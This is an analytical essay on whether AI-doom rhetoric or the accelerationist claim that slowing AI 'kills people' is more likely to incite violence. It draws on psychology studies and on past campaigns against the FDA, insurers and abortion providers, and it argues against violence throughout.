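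Safety advocates often attach a deadline to their warnings, whereas the charge that slowing AI kills people describes deaths that accumulate over time. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, by the extremism researcher Abrams (2026), quotes a documentary trailer in which a speaker knows people working on AI risk who "don't expect their children to make it to high school". A deadline like that implies that after some point no law or protest could help. An accelerationist who fails to persuade a legislature this year can try again next year, and success would still prevent the deaths that would have come later. Someone who believes extinction is imminent therefore has more reason to think lawful methods are too slow.

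The timing also makes the counter-charge more provocative in one way. Most people accept force in defence of others only against an attack under way or about to start. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so there is still time to negotiate a treaty. But if delay is murder, the murders are already happening, and a listener who took that literally might think it was too late for persuasion.

### Victims, culprits and blame

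Anyone who believes that AI will kill everyone, including themselves and their children, can think of violence as self-defence. The charge that slowing AI kills people gives most healthy people a weaker personal grievance, but it could give patients and their families a very strong one.

The two accusations differ more in whom they blame. Doom rhetoric can blame the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and their famous chief executives. The charge that slowing AI kills people falls on anyone who might slow it, including legislators, regulators, campaigners, voters and now the chief executive of Anthropic. Salon argues that no group has done more than the "doomers" to accelerate the race to build advanced AI. If that is right, some of the people Andreessen accuses of slowing AI have helped speed it up.

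In experiments reported in *The Devil You Know* (2005), Deborah Small and George Loewenstein let people punish someone who had behaved selfishly in a game played for money. People punished more severely when the wrongdoer had already been picked out, even though they learned nothing meaningful about the person. Taking money from a stranger in a game is far from violence, but the result is a reason to expect Stop AI's phrase, which names a company, to provoke more anger than Andreessen's sentence or the book's title.

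Mowshowitz's defence of the book's title rests on the difference between moral and causal blame, which may matter as much. Some safety advocates want to assign moral blame as well. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*, a commenter argues that technical warnings are not enough and that safety advocates should publicly condemn the "real-life, flesh-and-blood people who are driving these AI risks". The commenter includes people who fund the industry or defend it on social media, which extends the blame far beyond OpenAI.

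In some of the five experiments in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017), Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham described strangers in humanising or dehumanising language and asked participants how willing they would be to harm them. Dehumanising language made participants more willing to harm strangers for money, but not as punishment for immoral behaviour. The researchers' explanation is that people who want to punish want their victim to be a full human being who can deserve blame. If they are right, calling someone a "decel" or "doomer" may be less dangerous than calling them a "murderer", which means treating them as a responsible adult who has done something unforgivable.

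People can also care less about legal process when they are certain someone is guilty. In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence* (2001), Linda Skitka and David Houston had people read about a murder defendant who was either executed after a full trial or killed by a vigilante before the trial began. People thought the execution was fairer when the defendant's guilt was unclear, but considered the two deaths about equally fair when he was plainly guilty. This is worrying for anyone who calls opponents murderers and relies on listeners to leave punishment to the courts, and it applies equally to Andreessen and Stop AI.

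Both the charge and doom rhetoric also use violent imagery. A speaker at Stop AI's press conference said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF. Andreessen, paraphrasing an older manifesto, wants technology to be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown", and wants to get rid of the precautionary principle "with extreme prejudice", a phrase best known as a euphemism for assassination. His targets are abstractions, whereas the Stop AI speaker accused companies of threatening everyone's lives.

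Even mild metaphors can have some effect. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), Nathan Kalmoe showed people political messages that were either neutral or contained violent metaphors such as "fighting for our future". These metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, who are a small part of any audience but matter most here.

None of these experiments tested statements about AI, and approving of violence in a survey is very different from committing it. Sean Westwood and colleagues found in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022) that careless answers and vague questions had inflated earlier estimates. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about which wording is worse, but hardly any about how dangerous that wording is.

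### "If you believed that"

Critics often tell safety advocates that their peaceful behaviour doesn't fit their beliefs. Mowshowitz quotes about a dozen examples from social media. One person asked a campaigner why she didn't go and bomb a data centre if stopping AI was so important. Another thought it obvious that anyone who expected Altman to bring about human extinction would consider killing him justified. A third concluded from the movement's refusal to use violence that its members were cowards who "believe in nothing". The argument runs as follows:

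1. Safety advocates say that AI companies will probably kill everyone.
2. Anyone who sincerely believed this would use violence to stop them.
3. So safety advocates are either dangerous, if they accept violence, or insincere, if they reject it.

Mowshowitz calls this a trap, because critics can use either answer to silence the person who gives it.

Some argue that people who warn of AI doom must be either dangerous or insincere, because anyone who sincerely believed the warning would use violence to stop AI. This argument works just as well against accelerationists. Andreessen says that people who delay AI commit a form of murder, and by a crude count a long delay would kill hundreds of millions. By that reasoning, anyone who sincerely believed this would use violence to prevent the delay, so Andreessen, who proposes only persuasion, must also be either dangerous or insincere.

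Few people who press the argument on safety advocates would accept this version, and they would be right to reject it, because the second step is false in both arguments. People often believe that something terrible is happening and still refuse to use violence. They may think violence is wrong, know that it would fail, or suspect that their belief is mistaken. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of people who feared in 1945 that the spread of nuclear weapons would end in nuclear war. They spent years building an international system to limit the weapons, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it.

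Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* makes a more philosophical version of the argument. It calls the movement's public condemnations of violence sincere, but argues that many safety advocates are utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, and that by this reasoning a large enough harm would justify any response. It concludes that they have built "an ideology with no logical ceiling on justified action".

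This would be a serious objection to someone who cared only about consequences and thought violence would work. But it applies at least as well to the counter-charge, because calling a well-meaning regulator a murderer requires ignoring the regulator's intentions and looking only at the deaths. Garry's List quotes a college essay by the man arrested for the attack on Altman's home: "I give very little credence to intentions if the results do not match." Tan offers this as a sign of where doom rhetoric leads, but Andreessen's accusation also judges people by results rather than intentions.

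### Is the objection to violence only practical?

Safety advocates have mostly answered that violence would fail. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares wrote, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." The AI Daily Brief lists other posts from the days after the attack. In one, Soares argued that killing for a cause makes leaders feel that supporting it would be a cowardly surrender to terrorists. In another, the AI researcher David Krueger denounced violent attacks and said they would backfire.

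Critics noticed how practical these answers were. An accelerationist who posts as "Accelerate Harder" objected that opposing violence because it doesn't work is different from simply not wanting it. Garry's List makes the same complaint about Yudkowsky. When a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't attacking data centres himself, he asked in return whether a headline saying he had would make anyone think AI had been stopped. Tan calls this restraint "strategic, not moral".

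Mowshowitz thinks violence is both immoral and ineffective, and that it would be immoral even if it worked. In his view, people dwell on its ineffectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong. Yudkowsky, by contrast, says he emphasizes the practical argument because it should persuade even readers who would not be convinced by hearing that his allies are good people with morals. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent an attack, because someone planning one has probably already found a reason to think the moral rule doesn't apply.

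The practical argument against violence is not enough on its own. It would fail whenever someone thought of an attack that might succeed. The moral rule is most useful in that situation, because people desperate to prevent a catastrophe are bad judges of whether they have found an exception.

Yudkowsky's practical argument against violence toward the AI industry is that no single person or company matters enough for it to work. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips that company would have used. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, he argues, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares such violence to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work no matter how sure the parent was of the diagnosis.

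Commenters found weaknesses in this. One thought the puppy comparison would persuade nobody who needed persuading, since puppies have nothing to do with cancer and Altman has some influence on AI. An attacker probably thinks that removing one driver of the race would buy time. Another commenter suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that the public and politicians turn against violent movements, so an attack would lose a movement the laws that could stop AI. That reply depends on evidence from other movements. One commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Others objected that successful violent movements hide or excuse their violence afterwards, and that researchers may be reluctant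 to publish findings that favour violence.

The same practical argument should discourage violence by accelerationists. Many people in many countries want AI slowed, and an attack on one of them would win sympathy for the rest. Accelerationists also have less need for violence. Yudkowsky thinks a ban must be effective everywhere, because a company could build superintelligence in Iceland if it were legal only there. So his opponents need only one country to refuse, and they can try to achieve that by lobbying.

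### Force used by states

Yudkowsky accepts some uses of force. He wants an international treaty that would gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of supervised data centres. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Garry's List shortens this to a call for "airstrikes on data centers" and counts it among the rhetoric that led to the attack.

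Yudkowsky answers that people can predict and avoid lawful force, unlike private violence. A person who pays taxes knows that the police won't come for them, but nobody can know what would satisfy a stranger with a petrol bomb. He wants Altman to have nothing to fear except laws that apply to everyone, including a new one against building superintelligence.

The distinction between state force and private violence is sound, and critics rely on it themselves whenever they support the police or the army. It doesn't make the policy harmless. Yudkowsky would enforce the treaty even against North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, although he doubts that it would retaliate with them. People can reasonably find that foreign policy frightening, but it doesn't show that he secretly favours private attacks.

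One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence but denied that states always provide it. The commenter argued that Parliament fought Charles I in the English Civil War because the king was violating the established rules, and wrote that we should neither expect nor hope that reasonable people will refrain from acting against those "who seem to be trying to kill everyone". This is close to the conclusion that critics attribute to the whole movement, and it shows why the movement's leaders have to keep arguing against that conclusion. The word "trying" also implies an intent to kill, whereas Yudkowsky describes AI developers as blind to the danger.

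Some people break the law without using violence. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* reports that Stop AI planned to argue in court that its blockades were necessary. The necessity defence can excuse a crime committed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm, and climate activists have tried it with mixed results. The group hoped that winning would let it keep blocking the entrances of AI companies. Its members were sincere enough to risk prison but chose nonviolent blockades, which is evidence against the claim that sincere believers must turn to violence. An accelerationist who defied a ban to develop a medicine could try the same defence.

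The lawful responses to the two beliefs are less alike. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone can ask for a general ban, under which developers know in advance what they may not build and face no punishment if they comply. Someone who thinks that delay is murder can also ask for a general change, such as repealing the rules that slow AI down. But the usual lawful response to murder is to prosecute the murderer. Taken literally, Andreessen's accusation would mean trials for people who had campaigned, legislated or postponed a product, all of which was legal at the time. Stop AI's accusation would likewise mean trials for OpenAI's staff.

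The claim that sincere safety advocates must be violent may also do harm by making accelerationists afraid of them. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues studied a similar fear among Democrats and Republicans in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (2022), using surveys and experiments with 4,741 people. Members of each party overestimated the other's support for violence and willingness to commit it by 245% to 442%. Telling people the true figures reduced their own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to engage in it by 44% in another. People who think their opponents are violent seem to find violence more acceptable, perhaps because it looks like self-defence. Exaggerating how dangerous either safety advocates or accelerationists are could therefore put that group at risk.

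Finally, how people might use a belief has no bearing on whether it is true. Yudkowsky mocks the idea that superintelligence must be safe because believing it is dangerous might lead to violence. His point also applies to the accelerationists' prediction that delaying AI would let many people die. If that prediction is true, it would still be true if someone used it as an excuse to attack a safety advocate.

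### The case that doom rhetoric is worse

In doom rhetoric, the threatened harm is extinction, the largest possible, and a few well-known executives seem to be causing it. Abrams argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She compares them with followers of the Islamic State, who believed that ordinary moral rules no longer applied in the last days. The charge that slowing AI kills people doesn't predict a comparable catastrophe, since most people would live out normal lives even during the longest delay.

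Abrams offers examples of violent people who held apocalyptic beliefs, but these don't show how often such beliefs lead to violence. Her own article cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they believed they were living in the end times. Almost none of them have attacked anyone, which suggests that such violence is very rare. Doom rhetoric could still be more dangerous than religious prophecy, because someone who believes that AI will kill everyone might think they can prevent it by stopping a few people, while most religious believers don't think that about the end times.

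The same article makes it harder to blame safety advocates alone, because Abrams thinks industry leaders have often led the way in creating apocalyptic stories about AI. She cites statements by Altman and by Elon Musk, who runs a rival company. A frightened listener may find their warnings more convincing than Yudkowsky's, since Altman and Musk seem to be speaking against their own interest.

Abrams concludes that leaders should be open about risks but avoid "doomerism" and keep to the facts. This is good advice if the fear is exaggerated, but it doesn't help someone who has looked at the evidence and honestly expects extinction. Yudkowsky argues that a society might fail to deal with a real danger if it let a disturbed person's possible reactions decide what others may discuss. His argument justifies the warning and the book's title, but not the phrase "attempted murder", because safety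 advocates can describe the danger fully without it.

### The case that the counter-charge is worse

Andreessen used the word "murder" in his movement's best-known essay. On the safety side, the equivalent phrase comes from a group that has trouble getting people to attend a press conference. Mowshowitz acknowledges that a few people on his side call opponents murderers, but the most prominent safety advocates mostly talk about what AI would do.

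Andreessen also had far more influence. When the essay appeared, Axios reported that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, listened to him and was about to host him as a star guest at a forum on AI. By April 2026 accelerationists had allies in the White House too, and Wright reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation and the candidates who support it. People with this much influence can legally act on a belief that their opponents are killers, though Brockman has not accused anyone of murder by donating.

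Safety advocates have money as well. Garry's List says that more than $1 billion has gone to advocacy about extinction from AI, and that the Future of Life Institute received a single cryptocurrency donation worth over $660 million. Whether or not those figures are right, the movement can't be both a powerless fringe and a lavishly funded campaign, and each side tends to use whichever description suits it. The heads of several AI companies now favour a slower pace too, so both camps include powerful people.

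Power may also make violence less likely. Wright argues that some people who fear AI are enraged because rich and influential people seem to be denying their arguments a fair hearing. He sees no reason to blame the attack on Altman's home on Yudkowsky's arguments more than on this frustration. If he is right, an accelerationist who can call a senator has little reason to use violence, while a young man who thinks nobody will listen may talk himself into it. In that case, Brockman's money could help provoke violence against his own industry by adding to the frustration.

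The strongest reason to worry less about the counter-charge is that hardly anyone seems to act as if it were true. Accelerationists raised no public outcry about deaths when Anthropic delayed its training run, and Andreessen's sentence is only a few words in a very long essay. Many safety advocates, by contrast, have changed careers because they expect a catastrophe. A claim that few people take literally will probably inspire few attacks, though it may still help people justify hostility they already feel.

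### What each case predicts

If doom rhetoric is more dangerous than the charge, we would expect attackers to mostly target AI executives and their offices, and to talk about extinction and time running out. We would also expect attacks to become more common after a striking advance in AI or a widely publicised forecast, and safety advocates to face much less violence than the people they criticise.

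If the charge that slowing AI kills people is more dangerous than doom rhetoric, most of its harm would likely come through institutions. Safety advocates would likely face lawsuits, investigations and well-funded campaigns, along with personal threats that call them killers. The hostility would probably also grow as slowdowns became longer and legally binding, because a voluntary six-week delay gives accelerationists much less to be angry about than a ten-year ban.

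Perhaps neither kind of rhetoric matters much. Mowshowitz points out that threats and violence against American public figures have risen across many issues, which calls for an explanation unrelated to AI. The reaction to the April attack that he found most alarming came in Instagram comments, where members of the public cheered it for reasons unrelated to extinction. If he is right about the cause, many attackers should have grievances other than extinction, such as lost jobs or a data centre near their homes, and executives in other unpopular industries should be in similar danger.

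Counting attacks on each side isn't enough to decide between these possibilities. Far more people have probably heard that AI might kill everyone than that delaying it is murder, so doom rhetoric could be linked to more attacks even if each person who believed delay was murder were more likely to commit one.

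## Earlier campaigns that called delay or denial killing

Long before Andreessen's essay, campaigners accused drug regulators, government scientists and health insurers of killing people by delaying or refusing treatment. Opponents of abortion were the bluntest, accusing doctors of murder, though for an act rather than a delay. Some of the accused faced only a hostile hearing, one became friends with his accuser, and others were killed by people who believed the charge.

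### Drug regulators and the invisible graveyard

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of effective new drugs then fell from an average of 43 a year to 16, according to Econlib. Critics complained of a "drug lag" behind countries such as Britain, and some libertarians called its victims the "invisible graveyard".

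Around 1990 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, estimated how many people had died while the FDA reviewed drugs that could have saved them. CEI's *Deadly Overcaution* starts from the FDA's own announcements that a new drug will save lives, then multiplies the lives the drug could save in a year by the length of the review. Streptokinase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks, could save 11,000 lives a year and spent two years under review, so the estimate was 22,000 deaths. For misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers in people who take a lot of aspirin and similar painkillers, the estimate was 8,000 to 15,000 deaths in nine and a half months.

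Both counts assume that every patient who might benefit would have taken the drug. The misoprostol figure also assumes that cutting ulcers by 94% would cut deaths by 94%. A trial of nearly 9,000 arthritis patients later found that the drug cut serious complications by about 40%, which would reduce the count to roughly 3,000 to 6,000 even if everybody had taken it. CEI admitted that the calculation was inexact and invited the FDA to produce a better one.

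It also quotes the drug researcher William Wardell, who wrote in 1978 that the heart drug practolol could be saving 10,000 American lives a year. By then the British manufacturer had withdrawn practolol from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. Wardell thought careful use would make these side effects trivial compared with the lives saved. Later trials showed that related drugs do prevent deaths after heart attacks, so the FDA's delay of almost ten years probably did lead to deaths, but its worry about side effects was reasonable.

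The campaign's best argument was about incentives. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* attributes this to the imbalance Flanigan described, in which the public notices deaths from bad drugs but overlooks deaths from delay. Patients who die for lack of an unapproved drug usually don't know it exists. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) points out that other victims are even harder to identify, because expensive testing rules stop companies from developing some drugs at all.

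A recent journal article, *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, still says that regulatory delay "kills people", but it also makes the useful proposal that regulators weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting one that works. Regulators normally demand evidence strong enough that a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of passing. For pancreatic cancer, the article reports that weighing both harms would raise the acceptable chance to between 24% and 28%, because the patients have so little to lose. Someone could accept this reform without believing that anyone at the FDA had killed a patient.

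The charge reached a much wider audience during the pandemic. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021) repeats a tweet from the previous month, which said that 14,696 Americans had died of COVID since Pfizer asked the FDA for emergency approval of its vaccine. Like the figure of 170,000 deaths a day, this is a crude count. Doses were scarce that winter and took weeks to protect anyone, so immediate approval would have saved only a small share of those people. The post also quotes a scientist who said the FDA was "inadvertently killing people" by holding up home tests. This accusation is much milder than Andreessen's because "inadvertently" excludes any intent to kill.

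Defenders of the FDA reply that its reviews save lives. An essay from the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, criticizes an American tendency to mistake scientific review for bureaucratic delay. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved before 1962, it judged about a third ineffective, so a fall in the number of new drugs was partly an intended effect of the law.

Nobody seems to have attacked an FDA official over the drug lag, and the campaign largely won. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites research showing that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA approved new drugs an average of 90 to 100 days earlier than its European counterpart. For cancer treatments in the 2010s, it was first 95% of the time. CEI's method, applied now, would attribute deaths to delays by European regulators.

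### "Statistical murder"

John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, and his student Tammy Tengs compared 185 ways of saving lives, from cancer screening to limits on arsenic. They calculated that the United States could save another 60,200 people a year at no extra cost by moving money from the least efficient measures to the most efficient. In written testimony to Congress in 1995, Graham called the failure to do so "statistical murder".

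The law professor Heinzerling (2002) disputed the figure in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental rules, of which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 into effect. Tengs said that she and Graham had treated only 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused, so they must have assumed that companies were paying to comply with at least 59 rules that the EPA had never put into effect. In their calculation, they then moved that money to better uses. Tengs replied that companies might have taken some of these measures anyway. Heinzerling thought this implausible for such expensive controls.

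The study also discounted future benefits by 5% a year, which made preventing cancer look like a poor investment because the disease takes decades to develop. Heinzerling calculated that, at that rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now matter less than one death today.

Her most damaging point was that even if the total was right, the charge of murder applied more to doctors who didn't tell their patients to stop smoking than to environmental regulators. More than half of the possible savings were in medicine, and less than 2% could come from rearranging the EPA's own spending. Tengs herself insisted that the research was not an analysis of "the output of the regulatory system", although Graham had used it to argue for changing that system.

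Heinzerling was not a neutral critic, since she had testified against Graham's nomination to a government post, and her objections don't rule out that better spending would save lives. But they show how a count of preventable deaths can turn into an accusation against people who had little to do with most of them. Graham, meanwhile, gained power over those he had accused when the Senate made him head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations in 2001, with 37 votes against. He soon sent two rules back to the EPA. *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, a later article by Graham, draws on his years in the job to argue that weighing costs against benefits had also helped to protect and advance life-saving rules.

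### Larry Kramer and Anthony Fauci

In May 1988 the AIDS activist Larry Kramer published *An Open Letter to Dr. Anthony Fauci* in the Village Voice, a New York weekly. Fauci oversaw the government's research on AIDS treatments. Kramer (1988) wrote that Fauci was making decisions that led to other people's deaths, and added, "I call that murder." He compared Fauci to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann and called the health secretary, Otis Bowen, "no doubt the biggest murderer on the list".

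Kramer gave no death count, but his complaint was much more specific than Andreessen's. The government had set aside $374 million for research on treatments over four years. Fauci's committee had named 24 drugs as high priorities, but 11 were not yet in trials. Fauci told Congress that he lacked staff. When Representative Nancy Pelosi asked him what he would do if he had AIDS, he said he would probably take whatever he could get, even "in the street".

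Kramer was right about aerosol pentamidine, which the FDA approved the following year. It prevents a type of pneumonia that was killing many people with AIDS. Kramer also listed six other drugs that Fauci had failed to test, but none became a treatment for the virus itself. Gonsalves (2023), in *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, recalls that most drugs entering the approval process in those years didn't work, or didn't work well enough. Effective drug combinations arrived in the mid-1990s. Delays in testing may have led to many deaths, but most of the people who died needed treatments that nobody had yet found.

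On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 members and supporters of ACT UP, the protest group Kramer had helped found, blocked the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. *How AIDS Activists Fought for Patients' Rights* (Takach 2022) reports that they set off smoke bombs and chanted, "Hey, hey, FDA, how many people have you killed today?" Some lay down behind cardboard tombstones, one reading "I got the placebo", and police arrested 176 people, according to the David Wojnarowicz Foundation. Frank Young, who ran the FDA, was frightened enough to wear a bulletproof vest to a speech a few months later. The HIV magazine POZ says he opened the speech by advising people to stand clear of him for their own safety.

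The protesters had also prepared a list of demands, and a committee of ACT UP members had taught themselves how drug trials worked. A year later the government accepted their idea of a "parallel track", which gave unapproved drugs to patients who had run out of other options while trials continued. POZ's *All in Good Time* records that in 1992 the FDA adopted "accelerated approval", which allows a drug onto the market on early evidence. ACT UP's members disagree with David Kessler, Young's successor, about how much they contributed to these changes. Kessler has suggested that the FDA would eventually have approved the life-saving drugs anyway. The activist Peter Staley accuses him of leaving the activists out of the history.

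Fauci later described the letter without bitterness. "He got my attention, and I listened," he told LAist after Kramer's death in 2020. The two men had become friends, and Kramer was furious when Fauci received death threats during the COVID pandemic.

Fauci had money to spend and rules he could change, and ACT UP could tell him which changes it wanted, so we can't conclude that the insult produced the friendship. The hostility also continued despite the cooperation. In June 1990 protesters with whistles and air horns drowned out a speech by Bowen's successor, Louis Sullivan. *Did AIDS Protest Go Too Far?* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that the protest caused debate among people at the conference. A later activist poster, catalogued under the same title as Kramer's letter, *An Open Letter to Dr. Anthony Fauci*, called Fauci a murderer again and objected to his being a guest of honour.

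Kramer didn't always oppose violence. In 1990 he told the Wall Street Journal that the time for it had arrived and that he would like to see "an AIDS terrorist army", though he doubted that he had the courage to join one. The Nation's *Larry Kramer’s Righteous Rage* reprints his remark about the army, which never appeared.

Gonsalves, an ACT UP veteran who now teaches public health at Yale, says that libertarians and drug companies took up the slogan "the FDA is killing us" as an emotional argument for weakening the agency. He counts this among the great regrets of his life. ACT UP had come to want "Access AND answers", meaning early use of drugs along with proper trials to see if they worked, but the demand for trials was much less useful to companies whose drugs might not work.

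### Ageing and the singularity

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, were counting the deaths from delay in the 1990s. One of them was Yudkowsky, long before he wanted superintelligence banned. At 17 he believed people should hurry towards the "singularity", the point at which minds smarter than human ones take over invention. In *Sites*, an email announcing his essay "Staring Into The Singularity", Yudkowsky (1996) summed up the essay's interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In a later version of the essay, he complained that 150,000 people were dying every day.

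In another email, *Cryonics propaganda*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he could snap his fingers "in time to the planetary death rate", or nearly two snaps a second. He thought people had become so used to death that they no longer saw it as a tragedy, but he didn't accuse anyone of murder.

Yudkowsky's change of mind is useful evidence about the argument because he went from wanting the greatest possible speed to wanting a ban while still caring about the people who die each day. His estimate of the danger changed when he came to believe that superintelligence might kill everyone, himself included. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he explains that he hadn't said "Stop" in 2001, when he had already noticed the problem of making AI friendly, because he "did not realize, on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me".

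*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002) is the most famous story about the harm of delaying a cure for ageing. A dragon demands ten thousand people a day to eat, and eventually a hundred thousand, all of them old. The king builds a railway to deliver them. His moral adviser argues that being eaten gives human life its dignity, but a small boy in the audience says he wants his granny back. The kingdom then spends twelve years building a missile to kill the dragon.

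The fable attacks complacency. The king wastes years hunting tigers and snakes while petitions for the missile lie in a cupboard, and Bostrom's stated moral is that defeating ageing is "an urgent, screaming moral imperative". But the dragon is the only killer in the story, while the people who defended it are pompous or distracted and the king is capable of reform.

The story also contains a safety delay. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells the king that the missile is ready and has passed every check. Firing it that night would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by four years. The king sends her back to check everything again. Four more years of tribute would kill about 146 million people, so the extra week is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a miss by half a percentage point. Bostrom's later paper on superintelligence involves the same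 kind of tradeoff, except that a failed missile leaves humanity alive to build another.

Zoltan Istvan, who ran for president in 2016 as a transhumanist and toured the country in a coffin-shaped bus, used harsher language. In one column he asked when hindering life-extension science becomes a crime, or even genocide. Though phrased as a question, this shifts the blame from death itself to people who get in the way of a cure. Cannon (2015), in *Transhumanists Should Disavow Zoltan Istvan Candidacy*, organised a petition against his campaign, mainly because Cannon thought Istvan was making needless enemies among religious people. In Merion West's *Why Transhumanism Is Unrealistic and Immoral* (2024), a critic who likes Istvan personally wrote that his more recent article on the slow pace of research "took a dark and disturbing turn". No violence seems to have come of any of this, and few people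 blame anybody for deaths from old age.

### Health insurers

Insurers decide whether to pay for existing treatments for named patients, so a wrongful refusal is more like preventing a rescue than slow research is. In 1996 Linda Peeno, a doctor who had reviewed claims for the insurer Humana, told Congress that she had caused a man's death nine years earlier by refusing him an operation. She said the decision had saved the company half a million dollars and that nobody had ever held her accountable for it.

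In 2007 another insurer, Cigna, declined to pay for a liver transplant for Nataline Sarkisyan, a 17-year-old in California. It reversed its decision after a protest outside one of its offices, but she died within hours. Her family's lawyer said he would ask prosecutors to charge Cigna with murder or manslaughter, but no charges followed.

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of deaths from denied claims. Campaigners often cite a 2009 study by Andrew Wilper and colleagues, but it linked about 45,000 American deaths a year to a lack of health insurance, not to insurers denying claims.

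On 4 December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in Manhattan. Investigators found the words "delay", "deny" and "depose" on ammunition at the scene, apparently a reference to the ways insurers avoid paying. Prosecutors charged Luigi Mangione, who pleaded not guilty. Police said he was carrying a note that called the industry's leaders "parasites" who "had it coming". UnitedHealthcare said Mangione had never been a customer.

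Many people online celebrated the killing, but polls found less support for it. In an Emerson College poll of 1,000 registered voters that month, 68% called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17% called them acceptable. Voters under 30 were almost evenly split, with 41% calling them acceptable and 40% unacceptable, though they were a small part of the sample. The research organisation NORC asked about responsibility for the killing, which was a better question. Around eight in ten adults said the killer bore at least a moderate amount, and around seven in ten said the same of insurers' refusals to pay, so many people blamed the industry without excusing the killer.

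Insurers reacted to the killing by hiring guards and removing executives' photographs from their websites. In June 2025, dozens of them promised to require advance approval for fewer treatments. A federal rule issued before the killing had already required many insurers to decide approval requests faster, so it is unclear how much the killing influenced the promise.

### Abortion

Opponents of abortion who call it murder usually mean the word literally. They believe that a doctor who performs an abortion intentionally kills a human being. Around 1990, American doctors performed about 1.6 million abortions a year. If each one counts as a killing, the death toll was larger than in any of the other campaigns.

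Between 1993 and 2015, attackers killed 11 people, including four doctors, at American abortion clinics or because of their work there. The National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, has counted 26 attempted murders, 42 bombings and 200 arsons since 1977.

Some campaigners made the targets easy to find. Before Michael Griffin shot Dr. David Gunn in Florida in 1993, activists had circulated "wanted" posters with Gunn's photograph. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that later posters of this kind could count as threats, even though they didn't explicitly call for violence, because killings had followed earlier ones.

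After Gunn's death, Paul Hill, a former minister, drafted a public statement arguing that any force people may use to protect a born child is also legitimate to protect an unborn one. About thirty people signed it. The following year Hill shot and killed another Florida doctor, John Britton, and Britton's escort, James Barrett.

Scott Roeder, who murdered the Kansas doctor George Tiller in 2009, gave a similar explanation at his trial. He said that "the legal process had been exhausted", that babies were dying every day, and that Tiller would have continued if nobody had acted. A jury convicted him in under an hour.

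The Catholic bishops and the largest anti-abortion organisations condemned these murders. Some activists were more equivocal. Randall Terry, the founder of the protest group Operation Rescue, responded to Tiller's death by calling him a mass murderer.

Even so, hardly anyone who accepted the charge acted on it. In a 1998 poll by the New York Times and CBS News, about half of American adults, or around 100 million people, said that abortion was murder. Seven men committed all 11 killings. About a third of the people who called abortion murder also said that it was sometimes the best choice in a bad situation, which means many of them can't have meant what Hill meant by "murder". But in a movement that size, a few people who take the word literally are enough for killings to happen.

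### Comparing the outcomes

A handful of cases cannot show what causes violence. These campaigns were chosen because they are well known, and people remember a campaign that ended in killings more easily than one that ended in a new licensing rule. The campaigns also differ widely in size and length. Abortion has divided Americans for half a century, whereas few people outside Washington ever heard the phrase "statistical murder". The cases can still show exceptions to explanations that seem obvious.

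| Campaign | Named culprit within reach | Someone to negotiate with | Leaders' attitude to violence | Personal grievance | Known killings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug lag | No, mostly an agency | Congress and the FDA | Hardly arose | Weak, since most victims never knew | None |
| "Statistical murder" | No | Congress and the White House | Hardly arose | Weak | None |
| AIDS | Yes, Fauci and others | Fauci and the FDA | Kramer at one point favoured it | Very strong | None |
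| Life extension | No | Few obvious opponents | Hardly arose | Widespread but vague | None |
| Health insurance | Yes, executives | Mostly individual appeals | No single leadership | Strong for some patients | 1 |
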